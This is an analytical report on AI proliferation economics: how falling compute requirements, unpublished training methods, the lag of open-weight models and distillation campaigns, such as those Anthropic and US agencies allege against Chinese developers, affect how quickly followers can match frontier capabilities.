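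The highest estimates come from Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher, a researcher at MIRI, argued that catching up to the frontier may well be faster than advancing it, because followers know that the goal is reachable, may know how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. For each of a series of capability levels, Scher identified the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and measured how fast the requirement fell. The median decline across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels with better data was about 60-fold.

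The results for individual levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000 times a year. The highest value came from a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, using an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less, a difference that a week of research is unlikely to explain. A commenter suspected that a couple of wasteful models like Grok 3 accounted for the whole result. When Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, the weighted average fell to 44, but the median stayed at 16.

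Other objections are harder to answer. Developers increasingly tune their models for benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data, so later models may look more capable than they are. Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, which a comparison of training compute does not count. Even so, the same commenter forecast that the compute needed to reach one level of capability would fall about 13-fold over the following year. Scher expected a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

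Catching up is the right thing to measure for the spread of dangerous capabilities, so a factor of 3 a year is probably too low. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes post-training, is a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. But both 2025 studies could use only models whose training compute is known or can be estimated, which excludes many models from secretive developers. They also describe a period when much of the know-how was public, so they can't show how fast followers would have caught up without it.

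The price of using a model of fixed capability has fallen faster still, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the benchmark. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* explains that this overstates algorithmic progress, because prices also reflect cheaper hardware and commercial decisions, and because developers often use extra compute in training to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

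### What the estimates mean in money

The largest training runs today use roughly $10^{26}$ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 a year, a capability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP today will take $10^{26}/27 \approx 4\times10^{24}$ FLOP in three years. If it falls by a factor of 16 a year, the same capability will take $10^{26}/4096 \approx 2\times10^{22}$ FLOP.

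DeepSeek's accounts let us convert this into dollars. Dividing V3's pre-training compute by its chip rental cost gives about $6\times10^{17}$ FLOP per dollar. The last column of the table also allows for chips getting cheaper, using the figure from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year.

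| Yearly fall in required compute | FLOP needed after three years | Rent at today's chip prices (US dollars) | Rent with cheaper chips (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10^{26}$ | 160 million | 74 million |
| 3 times | $3.7\times10^{24}$ | 6 million | 2.7 million |
| 6 times | $4.6\times10^{23}$ | 750,000 | 340,000 |
| 10 times | $10^{23}$ | 160,000 | 74,000 |
| 16 times | $2.4\times10^{22}$ | 40,000 | 18,000 |
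| 60 times | $4.6\times10^{20}$ | 750 | 340 |

At $160 million, only large companies, governments and very well-funded start-ups could afford the run, which would occupy 50,000 chips like DeepSeek's for more than two months. At $6 million, the run would be slightly larger than V3's, and an ordinary start-up with investors, a national laboratory or a rich criminal organisation could pay for it. At $40,000, a university group or a determined individual could manage it with eight chips in about three and a half months.

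The bottom row implies that in three years anyone could train a match for one of today's largest models for less than the price of a good laptop, which is hard to believe. Scher measured the 60-fold rate over about two years, with one particular weighting, so extending it for another three would be unwise.

An older projection is near the top of the table. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, quotes a think tank, the Center for a New American Security, as saying that the cost of any given capability falls about a thousandfold in five years. That is about a fourfold fall each year, close to the 3.9-fold fall you get by multiplying a 3-fold annual gain in algorithms by a 1.3-fold annual gain in chips.

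The same arithmetic shows how long a lead lasts. If a leader's budget is $R$ times a follower's, and the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of $g$ a year, the follower can afford what the leader has today after

$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

years. For a follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget, this is 3.4 years when $g$ is 3.9, and 1.5 years when algorithms improve 16-fold and $g$ is therefore about 21. If the follower gained only from cheaper chips, with $g$ at 1.3, it would take nearly 18 years. That is the most secrecy could achieve, and only against a follower who invented nothing and learned nothing from anyone else.

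Falling compute requirements weaken rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that governments would have to keep lowering such a threshold as methods improved, and that the approach would probably fail if a single consumer graphics card became sufficient.

### Gains that appear only in large runs

The table assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Recent work suggests that this is wrong for some of the most important improvements.

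Epoch AI describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared a modern transformer with the LSTM, the kind of network it replaced. At $10^{15}$ FLOP, the transformer reached the same loss with about 6 times less compute. At $3\times10^{16}$ it needed 26 times less, and if the trend held up to $10^{23}$, the advantage would exceed 20,000-fold. Most of this gain came from the original switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and amount of data. The 20,000-fold figure is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude, so its exact value is unreliable, but the direction is consistent with other findings.

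*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests on a tiny model, with 165 million weights, in which three improvements that work at any size together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. From a survey of earlier work, Josephson attributes a 10- to 50-fold saving in large models to the transformer alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while a developer has enough compute to exploit them. A developer with fixed compute would then stop improving, however good the published methods became.

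If this is right, the access effect is weaker for small actors than the table suggests. If compute requirements fall 3-fold a year, the follower in the example trains with more compute than DeepSeek used for V3, so methods that work only at scale would still work. If they fall 16-fold a year, the follower's run is smaller than GPT-3's, and many of the gains might not carry over.

Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That implies training efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 a year at this modest scale, though OpenAI may have trained the small model on the outputs of a larger one.

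### Inventing methods with little compute

If the leaders stopped publishing, followers would have to discover more improvements themselves, and the experiments would also need computing power. Barnett's 2025 study examines how much, using 36 pre-training innovations from Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two models whose developers described them in unusual detail. For each innovation whose original paper gave enough information, Barnett estimated the total operations in the paper's experiments and the combined speed of the chips.

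The compute required was often small by current standards. The experiments that introduced the transformer in 2017 took about $4\times10^{19}$ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations, in many cases because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, which researchers could check without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model's training across many chips, needed the equivalent of 50 Nvidia H100 chips.

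Barnett then counted how many of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a legal limit on compute. About half would have been possible if researchers could use no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, and about half if they could use no more than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Among innovations that needed significant compute, however, the number of operations required grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. If that continues, the median in 2028 will be around $10^{24}$ FLOP, and the typical hardware will be about 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels could then have some effect. The counts also leave out failed experiments, which may have used much more compute than the successful ones. They omit many of the later tests that showed an idea working in a large model, too. But researchers under a cap would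 economise on compute. The study doesn't cover post-training or innovations that closed companies did not publish.

Half the innovations do not necessarily account for half the progress. Josephson estimates that improvements that help only at scale account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain, and concludes that access to large amounts of compute gives a big advantage in research. The transformer complicates that conclusion, because it is Josephson's main example of an improvement that needs scale, yet its inventors developed it on eight chips. Researchers can evidently find such an idea with little compute, even if learning how well it works in a large model takes much more.

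A small team may well think of a technique and test it on a few chips, but testing whether it still works at $10^{25}$ FLOP costs millions of dollars. The team can skip that test if a published recipe already shows that the technique works at that scale. Keeping the recipe secret would therefore hold back poorly funded followers more than rich ones, who can pay for the test.

### What else a follower needs

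The rents in the table leave out trial runs, which even a follower with a good recipe needs, as the ByteDance team did. Data may be a more serious obstacle. Epoch AI suspects that most of the measured gains in efficiency come from better training data, including text that other models wrote, rather than from better algorithms. According to its article, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including the tasks they use for reinforcement learning. If Epoch AI is right, a developer that publishes its architecture and settings but not its data, as DeepSeek largely does, passes on much less than the full gain. The follower would need more compute than the table shows or have to get the data elsewhere.

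Skilled staff are also scarce. Spreading a training run across thousands of chips without leaving many idle is difficult, and the largest developers can outbid others for the people who know how to do it. Pilz and colleagues warn that money for chips does not guarantee a powerful model. The shortage of staff matters less as compute requirements fall, because a run on eight chips avoids most of these problems.

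Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Serving millions of customers takes far more chips, and reasoning models can be expensive to run even when they are small. Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series and found that the newer one, which took a tenth of the compute to train, cost more to use because it wrote much longer answers. These costs limit a follower's business more than its capacity for harm, because someone who wants help with a weapon may need only one copy of the model.

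### A frontier that moves on

By the time a follower can afford to train a model as good as today's best, the leaders will have a better one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about 5 times a year, while *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives about 4. At 5 times a year, a leader that uses $10^{26}$ FLOP today would use about $10^{28}$ in three years. If training methods also became 3 times as efficient each year, matching that later model with today's methods would take over 3,000 times as much compute as the leader's current run.

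Compute may not grow that quickly, and progress does not depend on it entirely. Epoch AI observes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and attributes this mainly to better data. A follower with few chips could in principle benefit in the same way if it could obtain the data.

A growing lead protects the leader's business, and it may help with defence where better models can counter weaker ones. But it does not make a given capability less dangerous once a follower has it. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, it could still do so however far ahead the leaders had moved.

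## How much frontier capability rests on unpublished methods

OpenAI stopped describing its training methods in detail with GPT-4 in 2023, and other leading developers also keep much of theirs private. How much this secrecy holds followers back depends on how much of a frontier model's capability comes from methods that outsiders don't know. If nearly all of it comes from computing power, a follower who read every internal document would still need the chips, and publishing the documents would do little harm. If much of it comes from the hidden methods, each publication could save followers a great deal of compute or time.

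### Scale and method in 809 models

The most detailed attempt to measure this from public data comes from three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected the training compute and test scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The test was MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, and they corrected the scores for lucky guesses. They then fitted the equation

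$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

where $y_i$ is the score of model $i$ as a fraction and $c_i$ is its training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, a scale that suits tests on which scores flatten out near 0 and 100%.

The last three terms separate shared progress from private advantage. The period effect $\delta_t$ is the same for every model released in the same stretch of about ten months, so it captures improvements that spread through the whole field. The company effect $\nu_j$ is the same for every model from developer $j$, whenever it was released, so it captures any lasting advantage that developer has. The remainder, $\varepsilon_i$, is specific to the individual model.

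Each effect can be expressed as a multiple of compute. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.789. At equal compute, models from the last period scored 0.692 higher than models from the first, which is equivalent to a $10^{0.692/0.789} \approx 7.5$-fold increase in compute. By the same conversion, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Differences within companies were nearly as large. After allowing for company and period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th.

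Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, company effects 14% and shared progress about 7%. The remaining 47% is specific to individual models. (The calculation adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit.)

The better-known result, that scale accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, concerns only the best models. Mertens and colleagues applied their equation to the top models of the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They attributed 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. The table shows how much each factor contributed to the change between the two models, in log-odds, and gives the same calculation for the smallest models from major developers that could score at least 15%.

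| Factor | Best models: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest models scoring 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company effects | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model effects | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| **Total change** | **+2.5** | **+0.1** |

At the frontier, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6% while compute grew about 5,000-fold, and the extra compute accounts for more than the entire gain. Among the small models, the compute needed for roughly the same score fell 50-fold because methods improved, with shared progress and company effects contributing about equally. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the compute needed fell close to 8,000-fold.

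They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay in the lead without better access to compute. But the danger from followers comes from their reaching a fixed level of capability later than the leaders, and the second calculation is closer to that situation. A method that does little to keep its inventor ahead can still make it far cheaper for others to reach a level the inventor has already passed.

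### Problems with the 80 to 90 percent

OpenAI and its closest rivals do not publish the training compute of their models, so Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is about $4\times10^{27}$ FLOP, forty times the roughly $10^{26}$ that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for the largest training runs. The model effect of −1.3 in the table could mean that GPT-4.5 used its compute poorly, but it could also mean that the compute estimate is too high. If GPT-4.5 used $10^{26}$ FLOP and nothing else in the equation changed, compute would have contributed about 1.7 of the 2.5 points, or two-thirds.

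When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai figures, DeepSeek-V3 became the top model, and compute still made the largest contribution. But their compute figure for V3, $10^{25.8}$ FLOP, matches a calculation that counts all the model's weights, though V3 uses only a small share of them on each token. Counting only that share gives about $3.3\times10^{24}$ FLOP, which lowers compute's contribution to the gain from Llama 2 to V3 from 1.5 to about 0.5, out of a total gain of about 1.8 implied by the two models' scores. Correcting every mixture-of-experts model in the data would also change the coefficients, so this only roughly indicates the size of the error.

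The equation also assumes that a tenfold increase in compute is worth the same to a small model as to a large one, but the appendix suggests it isn't. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, a tenfold increase was worth 0.47, and shared progress came to a factor of about 50 instead of 7.5. With these coefficients, too, compute would account for about two-thirds of the gain from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. Sixty-one models is a small sample, and compute may well be the largest single factor at the frontier, but a share of 80 to 90% looks too high.

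The study is least informative about the companies with the most to keep secret. It estimates that OpenAI is about ten times as efficient as a small developer, but the reported standard error implies a 95% interval from 0.2 to more than 500 times. The intervals for Anthropic and xAI are about as wide. Mertens and colleagues also excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute such models use while answering. Their main results therefore omit the best-known secret method of the period. When they included the ten models, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor.

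A company effect is also only an indirect measure of secrecy. It includes the benefits of good data, capable engineers and using stronger models as teachers, so it would appear even if the company had published everything it knew. Conversely, if a company kept a valuable technique to itself for six months before everyone else found it, the regression would count part of the benefit as a model effect, part as shared progress and very little as a company effect.

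### Redwood Research's case that the secrets are few

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders estimate that the information from a job at a frontier company is about as useful to an outside researcher as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The company employees they consulted typically gave similar answers. They doubt that the companies have much "secret sauce", because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones even though their developers have less compute and worse data. If the leading companies had powerful secret methods as well as more chips, the gap would probably be wider.

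Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used about $5.8\times10^{24}$ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model it released in January 2026. Its speculative estimate for GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, is $6.6\times10^{25}$. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Moonshot therefore came very close to GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute. If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, six months of progress explains only about a threefold reduction in compute. The rest is hard to explain if Moonshot lacked important know-how, unless it got much of its model's ability by distilling other companies' models.

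The 2.5-month figure is less relevant to followers than it looks, because Buck and Anders were estimating the value of inside information for making AI safe. They think none of the publicly known architecture changes since GPT-1 are important for understanding whether models will pursue the wrong goals, but a company trying to build a competitive model would value many of those changes highly. Buck, who drafted the piece, also talks to employees of frontier companies all the time and sometimes hears what sound like leaks of important proprietary information. A developer in another country may hear much less.

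Buck and Anders also list important past secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to balance model size against the amount of training text, before Google DeepMind published them. OpenAI also kept its work on training models to reason at length secret for about ten months before it released o1. Buck and Anders think OpenAI learned well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not by itself bring enormous gains.

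All of these are now public, and Buck and Anders suspect that there are fewer such secrets today. That is hard to know from outside, because outsiders usually don't learn that a secret method exists until it becomes public. In early 2024, for example, someone listing AI companies' secret methods could easily have missed the one behind o1.

The argument is also weak on data. Buck and Anders mention that even open-weight developers keep their data mixes secret, but they do not think this matters much. Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of the recent gains in training efficiency. If that is right, the leading developers may have few secret algorithms but a lot of valuable unpublished knowledge about how to choose, filter and generate training data.

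### When a trick helps a follower catch up

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can catch up by using it more efficiently. A technique narrows the gap only if it helps them more than it helps the leaders. If a leader with ten units of compute and a follower with one both adopt a technique that triples efficiency, they have the equivalent of thirty units and three, and the leader's advantage is still tenfold.

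The follower's own inventions don't reliably pass this test. Leaders can run more experiments and pay researchers more, and some techniques save proportionally more compute in larger runs. Epoch AI puts typical pay for junior researchers at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and at $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Many of the most notable advances of recent years, including large transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI or Google. Followers have some advantages too, because a small budget encourages efficiency and a risky idea that fails wastes less money on a small training run. DeepSeek was in this position when it developed its compressed memory and GRPO. But when a poorer company publishes a good method, richer ones can use it too.

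Epoch AI also doubts that copying can close a tenfold gap in compute, because knowledge flows in both directions and copying takes time. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. Epoch AI thinks distillation helps followers the most, but probably not enough to close the gap.

When a leader publishes a method it already uses, only other developers become more efficient. This is one of the few ways know-how spreads that clearly satisfies Epoch AI's condition. When followers publish their methods and leaders do not, publication favors the leaders, because they can add the followers' discoveries to their own.

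The condition also concerns only who is ahead, so a technique that triples everyone's efficiency does not meet it, even though it helps followers reach any given capability sooner.

### The lag of open-weight models

Redwood's argument depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Researchers usually measure this lag as the time it takes an open-weight model to match a closed model's performance. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the lag had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on its index.

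The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared open-weight and closed models only on cyberattack and defence. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight model on these tests in mid-2026 was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

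*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) give measurements from after September 2026.

| Published | Source | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Overall performance | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Overall performance | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
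| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Overall performance | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 days for Amazon Ergo |

The numbers come from different tests, so the table does not show a trend. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results. Its researchers also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so they think they slightly underestimated these models.

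The size of the gap also depends on the unit used to measure it. Epoch AI compares its 8-point gap to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI took eight and a half months to cover. At OpenAI's pace, the gap looks about twice as large as the four-month figure suggests.

Researchers can measure how far open-weight models lag only for capability levels those models have already reached. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, matched models from before those jumps, and AISI says this result does not predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and judged it significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American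 models, but probably the best open-weight model for such tasks when it came out.

Models with equal scores can also differ in usefulness. R1 matched o1 on a mathematics competition in January 2025, but *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. The paper considers the open-weight models of summer 2026 a bigger change, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

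### Why a short lag is compatible with valuable secrets

A follower can match a leader's results without learning its methods, most obviously by distillation. Buck and Anders concede in a footnote that developers probably used substantial distillation to train open-weight models, so the capability gap understates how far those developers' algorithms lag. If they are right, a leader's secrets could still help a follower a great deal, because the follower would lack the methods even if its scores were similar.

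Chips provide another explanation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that the lag of Chinese models could grow to about nine months, from between three and six. It cited tighter American rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies and stronger defences against distillation. If this forecast proves right, the earlier short lag will have depended partly on chips and distillation, and will be weaker evidence that the leaders had few secrets.

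Delays before release also hide part of the gap. According to *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025), companies hold leading models for months before releasing them to the public. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so the public lag was about four months. But according to Buck and Anders, an early version of OpenAI's method, known as Q*, had existed since at least November 2023. Counted from then, DeepSeek was about 14 months behind. This somewhat overstates DeepSeek's lag, since Q* was presumably much less developed than o1. Buck and Anders also think companies now release new models sooner because competition has increased.

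A lag in months measures how long an advantage lasts, not how large it is. If a leader kept finding techniques that cut training compute tenfold, and rivals took only four months to work out each one, the leader would always seem four months ahead, even if each secret were extremely valuable while it lasted. Publishing such a technique immediately would give followers a tenfold reduction in compute four months early. Whether it is worth keeping the technique secret for those four months depends on what the leader, or anyone else, would do with the time.

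Some secrets last much less time than that. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. But Anthropic has staff and chips that a small follower lacks, so its speed is weak evidence of how long the method would have remained out of reach for others.

### An idea and the practice of making it work

A training method usually consists of a compact idea and a lot of practical knowledge about making it work. The idea behind R1-Zero is to have a strong base model attempt problems with checkable answers and to reinforce the attempts that succeed. The practical knowledge includes clipping limits, rules for discarding useless questions, software that keeps thousands of chips busy, and the experience to tell whether a falling score comes from a bad setting or a broken machine. Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that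 people acquire it by doing the work and may never write it down.

A compact idea is hard to keep secret for long. Sometimes a rival can reproduce it after learning only that it works. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one company has shown that a breakthrough is possible, others are willing to spend heavily on repeating it.

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a well-documented case. Before DeepMind published the full method, a small academic team knew that the program went directly from comparisons of related protein sequences to a three-dimensional structure, and roughly what kinds of components it used. They did not know the detailed architecture, the quantity it minimised during training or its other training innovations. Within seven months they had built their own version, RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80% on a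 standard measure of accuracy, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch AI estimates that it took about half as much compute to train.

The outline was therefore enough to reproduce most of the original result. The missing 10 points may reflect details the team did not know, but the smaller amount of compute could also explain some of the gap. Similarly, when the ByteDance team tried to reproduce R1-Zero, the published formula was enough to achieve only part of the original result.

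The way followers divide their compute also suggests that ideas alone are of limited help to them. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) still use much more compute for experiments than for the final training runs of their models. If they could simply copy working recipes, experiments would probably take a smaller share. Some of that compute presumably goes to developing their own methods, rather than to filling gaps in other developers' methods.

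In the MIT data, the efficiency of a single company's models can vary by a factor of 41, even though the company has access to all of its own methods. Part of this variation must come from specialisation, since a model built for programming may do badly on a test of general knowledge. Mertens and colleagues also mention experimentation and the general uncertainty of training as possible causes. If a company gets uneven results from its own methods, an outside developer working from the published version can expect some failures too.

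The more detail a publication gives, the more it helps rivals. Announcing that reinforcement learning made a model reason better may start them looking in the right place. A report like the one on DeepSeek-V3 also saves them part of the work that normally follows, because it includes learning rates, a workaround for the chips' imprecise arithmetic and trials on smaller models. Withholding such details can therefore slow rivals down even after the central idea is common knowledge, though a very detailed report still leaves out some of what the engineers know.

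AI systems may eventually supply some of that missing experience. *Research acceleration*, OpenAI's account of how it uses AI agents in its own research, reports that in late 2026 agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. People still do much of the difficult practical work at OpenAI, but if agents keep improving at this rate and remain on sale to the public, a follower will be able to rent skills that it now has to hire or learn.

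## Routes other than publication: distillation, staff and theft

The leading American companies have published little about their training methods since 2023, yet Chinese companies have stayed fairly close behind. Epoch AI estimates that they have lagged by an average of seven months since then, with a range of 4 to 14. Chinese developers could read older papers and each other's, but these did not contain the leaders' newest methods, so they must have invented equivalents or obtained the methods or the resulting capabilities in some other way. A leader gains less from withholding its methods if competitors can get them, or the resulting capabilities, without publication.

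### What distillation transfers

Companies routinely distil their own models by training a smaller, cheaper model on a larger one's answers. The dispute is about using the same technique on a competitor's model without permission. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls this "adversarial distillation" when the access is unauthorised and a foreign adversary benefits (CNAS, 2026).

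Distillation passes on some of the teacher model's abilities but not its training method. DeepSeek trained several Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers, and Epoch AI gives their scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 |
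| Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 |

The ByteDance team also started from a 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, and reached 50% on AIME with its improved version of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. Training on R1's answers brought a model of that size to 72.6%. On this test, R1's answers were more useful to the owner of a mid-sized model than the published recipe for R1-Zero.

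Distilling R1 is cheap. Epoch AI estimates that it takes around 4 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-weight model on that much text once needs about $6 \times 32\times10^{9} \times 4\times10^{9} \approx 7.7\times10^{20}$ FLOP, which would cost about $1,300 at the chip rental price DeepSeek assumed for V3. Buying the answers from a closed model would cost far more than the training. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Fable, so 4 billion tokens would cost $200,000.

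The receiver still has to supply a good base model, and pre-training one takes most of the compute. Small students also lose a lot of ability, as the table shows, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. Distilled models may also do better on popular benchmarks than in general use. Imitation is rarely enough for reasoning across many kinds of task. Nathan Lambert, a researcher cited by Epoch AI, says such reasoning typically takes large-scale reinforcement learning. A company that distils a rival's model therefore still has a use for published methods such as GRPO.

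### The accusations against Chinese companies

In February 2026, three American developers accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. According to the law and policy site Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs, and Google documented similar attempts against Gemini. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the most detailed account and named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) followed in September and covered activity that Anthropic had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table combines the February figures with the September ones that Exame reported, all of which are Anthropic's allegations.

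| Company accused | When | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12 million |

Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through technical records of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Outsiders can't inspect these records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. But three competitors reported similar activity, which makes it less likely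 that Anthropic mistook ordinary use for a campaign.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a model gained. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have got 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges, or about 7,700 each. At that rate, DeepSeek's first 150,000 exchanges would have yielded just over a billion tokens, well below the 4 billion for distilling R1. Those exchanges may have been more useful than their token count suggests, because Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and used the grades as the reward for reinforcement learning. In its September report, Anthropic also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing their own customers' questions to Claude, so some of the later traffic may have been used to answer customers as well as to train models.

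In September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation made a much stronger claim in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a warning they issued jointly. They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

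The agencies infer that last point from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak support because a company could run a huge campaign and gain only modestly. Their list of the American models from which DeepSeek allegedly trained V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025 also includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. DeepSeek had published V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. Updated versions of the two models could explain part of the list, and the agencies may have mixed records from different periods. Either way, the list is poor evidence of how much the original R1 relied on American models.

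Chinese developers' own documents provide evidence that doesn't come from their rivals. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times in November 2026. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described taking about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them, and training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. These projects were open and mostly small, so they show that the practice is common but don't confirm the covert campaigns.

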